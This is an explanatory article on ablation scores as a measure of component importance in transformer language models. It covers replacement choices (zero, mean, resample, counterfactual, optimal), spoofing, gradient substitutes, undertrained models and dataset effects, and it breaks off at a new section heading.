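# Ablation loss as a measure of component importance, and its validity in undertrained models

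## What an ablation score is and why it is used

An ablation score measures how much one part of a neural network matters to the network's predictions. A researcher runs the network on some text and records its loss, then runs it again with the part's output replaced by a value that does not carry its normal information. The score is the increase in loss. Engineers who shrink networks use these scores to decide what to remove. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, use them to decide which parts to study more closely. The scores are easy to misread, especially in a model that has had little training.

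### The parts of a transformer, and the loss

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Inside a transformer each position has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers update in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers add to it and don't overwrite it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

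z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention layer and m is the output of the MLP block. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads side by side, each of which takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the stream. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one number per token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities.

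Ablation is convenient because a head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can remove that term and leave the rest of the model running. The same goes for any other component, meaning any part a researcher can remove alone, such as an MLP block, a whole layer, a single weight, or an expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Experts are MLP blocks, and such a model sends each token through only a few of them.

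Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one token, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 to the correct tokens at three positions. The losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303 nats, and their average is 1.461. If ablating one head changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, the average rises to 1.766 nats.

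Differences of a few tenths of a nat are large in language modelling. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 778-million-parameter transformer on 12.5 tokens per parameter and reached a loss of 2.205 nats on held-out text. With eight times as much data, the loss was 2.045, which is 0.16 nats lower. If removing a component raises the loss on that text by 0.16 nats, the component therefore reduces the loss by about as much as an eightfold increase in training data.

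### The definition

The ablation score of a component c is

score(c) = loss with c ablated − loss of the intact model

with both losses averaged over the same tokens. The loss of the intact model is the baseline loss. In the example above the score is 1.766 − 1.461 = 0.305 nats per token. A score of s nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token (its geometric mean) by e^(−s), which here is 0.74.

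A positive score means the model predicts this text worse without the component, and a negative score means it predicts the text better. A score of zero means removal made no difference on average, which can happen because the component was inactive on this text, because another component does the same job, or because worse predictions on some tokens cancelled better ones on others. All of these readings depend on the replacement value, since setting a head's output to zero can give quite a different score from setting it to its mean.

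The logic of ablation comes from neuroscience. In the early nineteenth century the French anatomist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. Without a cerebellum, according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, they lost coordination and balance. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, objected that losing a function along with a part does not show that the part alone was responsible, according to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. His objection applies equally to neural networks. In the 1860s Paul Broca made the method famous by tracing the speech loss of a patient known as "Tan" to damage in the left frontal lobe. Neural network researchers first used removal to prune networks, or make them smaller. In the late 1980s *Skeletonization*, by Mozer and Smolensky, defined a unit's relevance as the network's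 error without it minus the error with it, which is the ablation score, and deleted the least relevant units. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads one at a time in a translation model and measured BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. Only 8 of 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model, which lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. The heads with recognisable jobs, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were pruned last.

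### The question behind the number

The score measures only how much worse a particular model, with its particular weights, does on a particular text when one part is missing and all else stays fixed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define importance as the same difference and require that the ablated model differ from the intact one only in the value of the ablated component. They prefer to compute the loss against the intact model's predictions, whereas the definition above uses the true next token. In their version, removing a harmful component also raises the loss, because it moves the model's predictions away from those of the intact model.

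An ablation score can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that one head often takes part in several unrelated functions, and that ablating it disrupts all of them at once.

An ablation score also doesn't measure how well the model would do if it were retrained after losing the component, or if it had been trained without it from the start. Two 2019 studies give a rough idea of how much these results can differ. Michel and colleagues, who did no retraining, could remove about 20% of all the heads in their translation model before quality noticeably fell. Voita and colleagues kept training their model while they pruned it, and removed 86 of 144 heads, about 60%, for a drop from 29.6 to 29.36 BLEU. The models and languages differ, so the exact gap isn't reliable,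 but the chance to adjust probably explains much of it. Voita and colleagues also trained a model from scratch with just the 58 surviving heads, and it reached 28.95 BLEU.

### The case for the score

The main advantage of an ablation score is that it comes from an intervention. McGrath and colleagues describe ablation with the do-operator from causal inference. The experimenter sets a component's output to a chosen value, regardless of what the component would have computed, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Any change in the loss is then an effect of the change to the component, not the result of a common cause.

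Inspecting a network's weights or attention patterns is a poor guide to which components matter, compared with removing them. Mozer and Smolensky noted that a unit with large outgoing weights might not matter, because the effects of those weights may cancel out, the units that receive them may already be saturated, or the unit's activity may hardly vary. They tested this on a small network with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, but its weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The removal scores were 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the other three. Researchers also at first read attention weights as explanations of what a model was using, but as Kadem and Zheng recount, others then found that they could alter the attention pattern drastically and get the same predictions.

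Networks are also much better subjects for ablation than brains. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* treats lesion evidence as causal but only quasi-experimental, since a patient's condition before the injury can't be ruled out as an explanation. Broca's patient Tan, for example, had suffered from epilepsy since youth and had extensive damage to the left hemisphere, according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*. With a network, the experimenter can use the same weights and text in the runs with and without the part, and can put the part back afterwards. McGrath and colleagues mention a proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability, although their own finding that later layers compensate for a missing one complicates that view.

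An ablation score can also be computed without a hypothesis about what the component does. To label a head as positional, Voita and colleagues first had to define a positional head as one whose strongest attention falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. A head whose function nobody had thought of would get no label, but an ablation sweep tests every head the same way and can still flag it.

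The rise in loss after an ablation measures how much worse the model became at what it was trained to do, because loss is the quantity that training lowered. Loss can be computed for every token of any text, without designing a task. It is also more sensitive than accuracy. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and it remains the top guess, the loss rises but accuracy stays the same. Much of the literature still uses other measures. Michel and colleagues used BLEU and accuracy, and McGrath and colleagues used the logit (the value before softmax) of the model's top token, so numbers from different papers can't be compared directly.

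### Gradient size as a cheaper substitute

Ablating every component separately requires one run over the evaluation text per component, which takes a lot of compute in a model with thousands of heads. The usual shortcut is to estimate the scores from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when something in the network changes slightly. Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate α on each unit, with α = 1 for a normal unit and α = 0 for an absent one. They used the slope of the error at α = 1 to estimate the effect of setting α to 0. A single backward pass gives this slope for every unit.

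Li and Janson reject gradients as a measure of importance because the slope describes the effect of a small change, and removing a component is a large one. Mozer and Smolensky ran into a version of this problem with a network in which one hidden unit had learned a rule covering 15 of 16 input patterns and another handled the one exception. Using the slope of the squared error, they got 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, so the exception unit wrongly appeared more important. The squared error flattens out as the output approaches its target, so the patterns the network had learned best counted least. With the absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

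In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient size with ablation scores in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and one MLP block, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists eight to eleven. For each component, Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, and the fall in accuracy after replacing its output with its mean. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 for reversal over nine training runs with different random seeds. For sorting it averaged 0.27 over ten runs, and in one of them it was −0.18. Replacing the output with zero gave 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting, so the choice of the mean doesn't explain the weaker correlation for sorting.

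On sorting, the errors varied by layer. Heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients and small ablation effects, while heads in the last layer tended to have small gradients and large ablation effects. Average gradient size fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so the gradient partly measured depth.

This is decent evidence against using raw gradient size in place of ablation, at least on one of the two toy tasks. It is weaker evidence against the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, which also takes the head's output into account. They got better results pruning in order of that score than in order of their single-head ablations. Ye's sorting results may explain why single ablations can be a bad guide to pruning. Removing one of the components with a large gradient and a small effect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing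 them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times more than the individual results predict, but that overstates the gap because it compares the joint removal with one individual removal instead of the sum of several. For two components, the sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7. That is still a big discrepancy, and it is as much a problem for the ablation score as for the gradient.

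### Three meanings of "undertrained"

A model can be undertrained in the sense that it has had too few training tokens for its size. The benchmark here is an old rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which goes back to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. One of their methods was to fit the loss as

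L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that even an ideal model would have. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed budget more of one means less of the other, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, this is why one ratio can serve for models of all sizes. If α = β, the budget drops out and D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which comes to 20 when α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A.

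By this standard, the large models of the time were badly undertrained. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

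The figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on how the tokenizer splits text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives a more general figure for English of about 60 bytes per parameter. The rule estimates how to reach a given loss with the least training compute, but models keep improving well beyond that ratio. At 134 million parameters, Huang and colleagues got a loss of 2.693 with 12.5 tokens per parameter, 2.469 with 100 and 2.389 with 400. Developers now routinely train far beyond the ratio because a small model with a lot of training costs little to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls any model below the ratio undertrained, puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Among 257 base models that Huang and colleagues checked, the median dense model (one without separate experts) with 1 to 10 billion parameters had 1,040. Few recent releases are therefore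 undertrained in this sense, though models that researchers train for their own experiments may well be.

"Undertrained" can also refer to an early checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through its training. This sense is largely independent of the 20-token rule, since a checkpoint one tenth of the way through a run of 1,040 tokens per parameter has already been trained on 104 tokens per parameter. An early checkpoint also differs from a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Training usually ends by gradually reducing the learning rate, the size of each weight update, and an early checkpoint has not been through that reduction. Hoffmann and colleagues found that losses measured partway through a long run overestimate the loss a shorter run would have reached with a learning-rate schedule matched to its length.

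Finally, a model can be undertrained in the sense that it has not yet learned the behaviour under test. Even a language model trained on trillions of tokens can be undertrained in this sense for some rare skill, while a tiny transformer that reverses lists perfectly is not undertrained for that task. Ye applied a cutoff of this kind, measuring components only at list lengths where the intact model got between 20% and 75% of answers exactly right. Below 20%, an ablation can lower accuracy very little. Ye left out one reversal run because its accuracy never fell in that range.

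## Choosing what replaces the removed component

Later layers always read a value where a component writes, so a researcher who removes the component has to replace its output with another value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for this purpose. Even zero is arbitrary to the model, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. In one well-studied case, changing the replacement value makes the typical component's score nine times higher.

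### Five replacement values

Suppose a head writes 5 + s, where the signal s is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The loss is the squared difference between what the head would have written and what the later layers receive. The baseline loss is then 0, and the score equals the loss after ablation. The 5 is the same on every input, so all the information is in s. Writing c(x) for the component's output on input x, the five common replacements are:

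| Ablation | What replaces c(x) | Score in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Mean | μ, the average of c(x′) over a reference text | 1 |
| Resample | c(x′), where x′ is an unrelated input drawn at random | 2 |
| Counterfactual | c(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the edit |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | 1 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including the constant 5. The loss is 36 when the head would have written 6 and 16 when it would have written 4, for an average of 26. The method needs no reference text and works on any component. Li and Janson do not ablate the first position of the text, which holds the same padding token for every input. Heads may attend to this token when no other token stands out.

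Mean ablation removes the variation in a component's output and leaves its average in place. The head now always writes 5, and the loss is 1 on every input. The method needs a reference text to average over, and the average must not carry information about the input. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each position, but the prompts varied in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own value. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

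Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. This cuts the link to the current input but keeps the output within its usual range. Half of the time the borrowed signal is right and the loss is 0. The other half it is wrong by 2 and the loss is 4, so the average loss is 2. The score depends on which input is drawn, so a score from a single draw is noisy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares scores from two states of a model. It draws one replacement per head and uses it in both states, so that differences between draws don't affect the comparison.

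Counterfactual ablation also replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, but that prompt differs from the original only in the detail under study. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The edited prompt changes only the names. Replacing a head's output with its output on the edited prompt removes the head's information about the original names and keeps its information about the rest of the sentence. In the toy case, the score is 4 if the edit always reverses the signal, 2 if it picks the signal at random, and 1 if it produces a neutral prompt on which the head outputs 5.

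Counterfactual ablation only works if the prompt can be edited so that its words still line up with the original's. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word along by one position, so each of those positions would receive an output computed for the word before it. Li and Janson give similar examples with reordered directions and misspelt words. The method also removes only part of the component's information, because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original and the output taken from it may still carry useful information about them.

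Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when c(x) is replaced by a

In the toy case the average loss for a constant a is (5 − a)² + 1, which is lowest at a = 5, so the optimal constant a* is the mean. The mean is always optimal when the loss is a squared error and everything after the component is linear. Real models meet neither condition, and no formula gives a*. Li and Janson therefore start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights frozen.

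The mean can be a bad choice when later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a head outputs +3 or −3 equally often, and the next layer uses only the square of that number. The square is always 9, so it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the head never produces. This changes the square from 9 to 0, a squared error of 81. Replacing the output with a constant 3, or resampling it, gives an error of 0.

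### Deletion and spoofing

In the first toy case, every total ablation removes the same signal, yet the scores range from 1 to 26. Li and Janson explain such differences by splitting the damage into two parts. The deletion effect comes from losing the component's information about the input. The spoofing effect comes from a replacement value that misleads later layers. That value may cause the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and push later layers into states that never arose in training.

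For squared error the split is exact. The average loss with a constant a in place of c(x) is

variance of c + (μ − a)²

The first term is deletion, which is present whatever constant is used. The second is spoofing. The toy head has a variance of 1, so deletion accounts for 1 of the 26 points under zero ablation and spoofing for the other 25. Resampling adds the variance twice, because the borrowed value varies as much as the original, so one of its two points is also spoofing.

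With cross-entropy the difference can be much larger. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart and always gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. A replacement can therefore mislead a model even when it is a value the component normally produces.

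Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another way to see what a replacement value does. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, one a true statement and the other a false one, and place any replacement value v on a scale:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 gives the component its normal value, −1 gives it its value on the partner prompt, and 0 favours neither answer. In the toy case, with m = 5, mean ablation is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −5 on inputs where the signal is +1, and +5 on inputs where it is −1. In both cases, the later layers receive a signal of −5, which is five times as strong as the head's normal −1 signal.

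Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference text is balanced, but not on every prompt, because the midpoint varies from pair to pair. Since the formula divides by Δ, a small error in the midpoint produces a large dose when the component barely distinguishes the two prompts. They tested the scale on true-or-false questions in four models and on IOI in GPT-2-small, but the arithmetic holds for any task with paired prompts.

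### Why the optimal constant gives the lowest score

No replacement that is independent of the input can score lower than the optimal constant. The proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss over the data when the component's output is fixed at a. By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a. Now take any replacement R, constant or random, that does not depend on the input. If R happens to take the value r, the mix of inputs is the same as before, so the average loss is g(r). Averaging over the possible values of R gives

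loss with R = E[g(R)] ≥ g(a*)

Subtracting the baseline loss from both sides turns this into a statement about scores.

The result covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because there the replacement depends on the input.

Optimal ablation also gives a way to measure spoofing. Neither a zero nor an optimal constant carries any information about the input, so both replacements delete the same information. If zero ablation gives a higher score than optimal ablation, the whole difference must come from spoofing. The optimal ablation score is an upper limit on the deletion effect, because even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

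### How large the differences are in GPT-2-small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, one at a time, on IOI prompts. They measured the loss as the divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the intact model's.

| Ablation | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this score, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
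|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal scores are lower than the zero, mean and resample scores, and the gap is large. For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the zero-ablation score and about two thirds of the mean-ablation score. A researcher who reads a zero, mean or resample score as the value of the component's information will overestimate it several times over.

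The last column suggests that spoofing changes the ranking of components, which it wouldn't do if it inflated every score by the same factor. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because an edited prompt that shares most of its tokens with the original introduces few contradictions in the later layers. Zero ablation ranks the components quite differently from this reference, and optimal ablation comes closest to it. This is good evidence for optimal ablation but not proof, since the reference also has flaws. Counterfactual and optimal scores nearly agree for the median component, yet the average counterfactual score is more than eight times the average optimal score. A small number of components, which the two methods score very differently, must account for most of that gap.

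Li and Janson found more support for optimal constants in tests on circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that are meant to be enough for a task. Researchers had already identified a circuit for IOI by hand. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit with mean, resample or counterfactual values, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84 to 85% lower than the hand-made circuit's. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. If the hand-made circuit does contain the important parts, as the detailed work behind it suggests, then its higher loss under the older methods came mostly from spoofing by the parts outside it.

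### The limits of optimal ablation

The optimal constant is specific to a component, model and data set. A constant that Li and Janson fitted on IOI prompts may not be optimal on news articles, so scoring a component on both requires fitting twice. The optimal constant also depends on which other components are ablated. Some circuit-finding algorithms test thousands of candidate circuits, and fitting new constants for each would take far too long. Gradient descent may also stop short of the minimum, in which case the score on the fitting data is somewhat too high.

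Some spoofing remains even at the true minimum. Li and Janson give the example of a component that normally conveys strong and exact information about the input. Every value it could take points to a particular input, so there may be no constant that is neutral between those inputs. The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity.

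If the researcher fits the constant to the true next tokens rather than to the intact model's predictions, the constant is a small set of newly trained weights. It can then lower the loss by improving the model in ways unrelated to the missing component, and the score may turn negative. This risk is probably greater in an undertrained model, which has more loss left for new weights to remove.

### Is zero ablation ever the right choice?

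Sometimes the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most of the individual numbers that heads compute before their output matrix are spread symmetrically around zero. They ablated a random half of these numbers in several models. In Mistral 7B, whose baseline loss was 1.89, the score was 0.60 with zeros and 0.54 with means. In OPT 1.3B, it was 0.95 with zeros and 0.85 with means, a difference well within the variation between runs.

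Pochinkov and colleagues also tried replacing each number with its most common value, which they call its peak. This gave lower scores than the mean in both models, at 0.46 and 0.69, so the mean was not the best constant there. Resampling did far worse, scoring 2.63 to 3.99 in Mistral and 2.02 to 2.65 in OPT, partly because they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text. Most studies would use other prompts from the same data set.

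The choice matters even less for single weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, by replacing 75% or 100% of the weights in selected matrices. Using the matrix's average weight instead of zero changed the effect on the model's predictions by only about 2% in the median case, because the average weight is very close to zero.

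The outputs of whole heads and MLP blocks are another matter, and there zero ablation needs a defence. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, provide one. They studied heads that become active when developers train a model to reason step by step, and tested them by zeroing groups of heads and measuring accuracy on mathematics competitions and other benchmarks. They split a head's output as

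c(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average and δ(x) the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both terms and mean ablation removes only δ. Park and colleagues accept that the mean is often better on controlled prompts such as IOI. Their objection is that open-ended mathematics has no suitable average. The texts differ in length and meaning, and a given position may fall in the middle of a calculation in one text and at the start of a plan in another. A mean over such a mixture may not represent the head's normal output anywhere.

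That is a fair practical point, and it also weighs against resampling and counterfactual ablation. Their second argument is weaker. In a pilot with mean ablation, accuracy on one competition fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they removed five "reasoning" heads or five heads from the base model. Park and colleagues took the lack of separation as a reason to prefer zero ablation. But the two groups may matter equally, and a method isn't better just because it produces bigger differences. In their main experiment with the same model, the score on that competition fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when they zeroed the reasoning heads and to 53.0 when they zeroed the base-model heads. The groups in that experiment had between about five and ten heads, so even this difference could reflect the number of heads removed. Zeroing random groups of the same size would help to settle this.

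The dispute depends on whether μ is part of what the head contributes. Park and colleagues ask what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, so for them the loss of μ counts. They read a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. Someone who wants to know what information a head supplies should leave μ in place, because a constant supplies none. Even for pruning, the case for replacing the output with zero is not strong, because keeping a constant takes little memory or compute. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods do keep one, as a trained bias in place of the removed block.

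In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation and mean ablation gave conflicting results for the same head. The experimenter wanted to know which head in layer 12 drives a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head's output lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing that output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The constant part of the head's output apparently supported the feature, while the part that varies with the text did not. For a different feature and head, both methods lowered the activation by about 30%. These results come from one layer of one model, and they measure a feature's activation rather than the loss, so they don't show how much a head matters to prediction.

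Replacing components with zeros can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* tested a circuit by keeping only its components and replacing everything else. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher rate isn't evidence of a more complete circuit, because some components outside the circuit normally lower the predicted token's logit. Zeroing them removes that effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

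Zero is a neutral replacement in one setting, when the network was trained with dropout. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero at each training step, so later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing value. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a network. However, dropout also trains the network to spread the same computation over many components, which lowers every component's score and makes it harder to locate any particular computation.

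For components whose outputs are not centred on zero, the mean is a better default replacement than zero, and an optimal constant is better still if fitting it is practical. Running a second method takes little extra work, and a ranking that holds under both is more believable than the scores from either one alone. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gives an example from factual recall in GPT-2-small, where the first MLP block was the most important of 24 groups of components under both zero and mean ablation, although the size of the effect depended on the method.

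### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

When ablating an attention head, the researcher also has to decide how much the rest of the model may change in response. A head takes a weighted average of vectors called values. The weights are its attention pattern, which it computes by comparing two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Removing one head changes the residual stream, and therefore the queries, keys and values of every head in later layers. In a full ablation, the researcher lets all of these change.

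*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also defines a pattern-preserving ablation. The researcher first runs the intact model and records every attention pattern, then runs the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all heads forced to use the recorded patterns. Because later heads attend to the same positions as before, only the values they collect can change. The score then reflects the effect of the content the head writes, but not the head's effect on later attention patterns.

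Whether an ablation preserves attention patterns matters for heads that work in pairs. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, relies on a head in an earlier layer to find the right place. A pattern-preserving ablation of the earlier head reuses recorded attention patterns, so the induction head's attention does not change. The earlier head can therefore score near zero even if the induction head cannot work without it. The removal is also only partial, because the recorded patterns come from a run in which the ablated head was working and still carry some of its information.

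*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports similar results from both versions on checkpoints of small language models. But it measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times, and agreement on that measure doesn't guarantee agreement on the loss. Full ablation is the safer choice for an overall importance score because it includes every route by which the head affects the output. The pattern-preserving version is a useful second measurement. If a head scores high under full ablation and low with the patterns frozen, it probably matters mainly because it directs the attention of later heads.

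## Choosing the prompts, the tokens and the average

An ablation score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed four attention heads from a small language model. Removing them changed the loss on ordinary text about as much as removing other heads did, although the model needed these four for one task.

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model on simple stories and a retrieval task, in which a passage stated a secret code and the model had to repeat it some words later. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task. Xu set the outputs of these heads to zero and did the same with other heads in the layer. The table shows the results at step 4,000, when Xu considered the model fully trained. Xu measured accuracy on 2,000 retrieval prompts and loss on ordinary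 validation text.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Retrieval accuracy | Validation loss | Ablation score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 | – |
| The four chosen heads | 0.151 | 1.823 | 0.117 |
| Matched set of four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 | 0.096 |
| Random set | 0.831 | 1.754 | 0.048 |
| Head 6 alone (one of the four) | 0.807 | 1.740 | 0.034 |
| Head 15 alone (one of the four) | 0.596 | 1.725 | 0.019 |
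| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 | 2.257 |

Removing the four chosen heads destroys most of the model's ability to retrieve codes, while removing the matched set does not reduce it. The ablation loss barely reflects this difference. It is only 0.021 nats higher for the chosen heads than for the matched set, a smaller gap than the 0.048 nats between the matched and random sets. The loss is also misleading about heads within the group. Head 6 has a higher ablation loss than head 15, but removing head 15 lowers retrieval accuracy by 25 percentage points, while removing head 6 lowers it by only 4.

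A researcher who looked only at retrieval accuracy would wrongly conclude that the matched set does nothing, although the model performs worse on ordinary text without it. On a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting words, removing the matched set even raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.340.

Xu concludes that the chosen heads mostly do retrieval and contribute little to general language modelling. The accuracy figures support the first claim, but removing the chosen heads raised the loss on ordinary text more than removing either of the other sets did, which doesn't support the second.

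### Broad text, task prompts and single prompts

An ablation score depends on both the component and the data set. If the data set contains several kinds of token, the score is a weighted average of the scores on each kind. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 requires the model to retrieve something from earlier in the text. If removing a head raises the loss by 5 nats on those tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, the head's score on the whole text is 0.005 nats, so it looks negligible even though retrieval fails without it.

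Loss on broad text, such as a large sample of web pages, measures how much an ablation damages the model overall. This is useful for pruning a general-purpose model, but it is a poor measure of any one ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, give an example from GPT-2. They removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights from one copy of the model and a random 30% of attention heads from another. On simple stories, the loss rose by 1.87 nats without the neurons and by 2.50 without the heads, so removing the neurons appeared less damaging. The order reversed on the indirect object task, where the model has to choose between two names. The intact model got 94.8% right, the version without the heads 36.4%, and the version without the neurons 17.7%, which is far worse than guessing.

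Two samples of broad text can also give different results. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) tested repairs for mixture-of-experts models that had lost half of their experts. In the Moonlight model, sending tokens to the remaining experts gave worse predictions on Wikipedia articles than replacing the missing experts with a constant. On two other large text collections, sending tokens to the remaining experts undid 15 to 18% of the damage.

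Task prompts are much more sensitive to a particular skill, and the results vary widely between tasks. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) removed one layer at a time from several models. Removing layer 14 from OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming problems. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised its accuracy on the same mathematics problems by about 25% and lowered it on the programming problems by about 6%. Loss also depends on the task. *ElastiFormer* (Liu, Sui et al., 2024) removed increasing numbers of heads and MLP blocks from a Gemma model and found that the loss rose at different rates on mathematics and code.

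A high score on task prompts doesn't show that a component is specific to the task, because the model also needs general abilities to read the prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2-small on completing lists of four words that had already appeared once in the prompt. Removing any one of the five most important heads raised the loss on the final word by 0.412 nats on average. But removing them also raised the loss on arithmetic answers by about 0.27 nats, even though the intact model never got the arithmetic right. About 8% of random groups of five heads showed at least as large a gap between the two tasks, and in a larger rerun 27% did. So there is no good evidence that these heads, which clearly matter for copying, are specific to it.

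A single prompt can show that a component mattered to one prediction. This is a good starting point for tracing how a model arrived at a particular answer, but it doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. Even rewording a prompt can change the effect, since different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026).

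### Two measures of in-context learning

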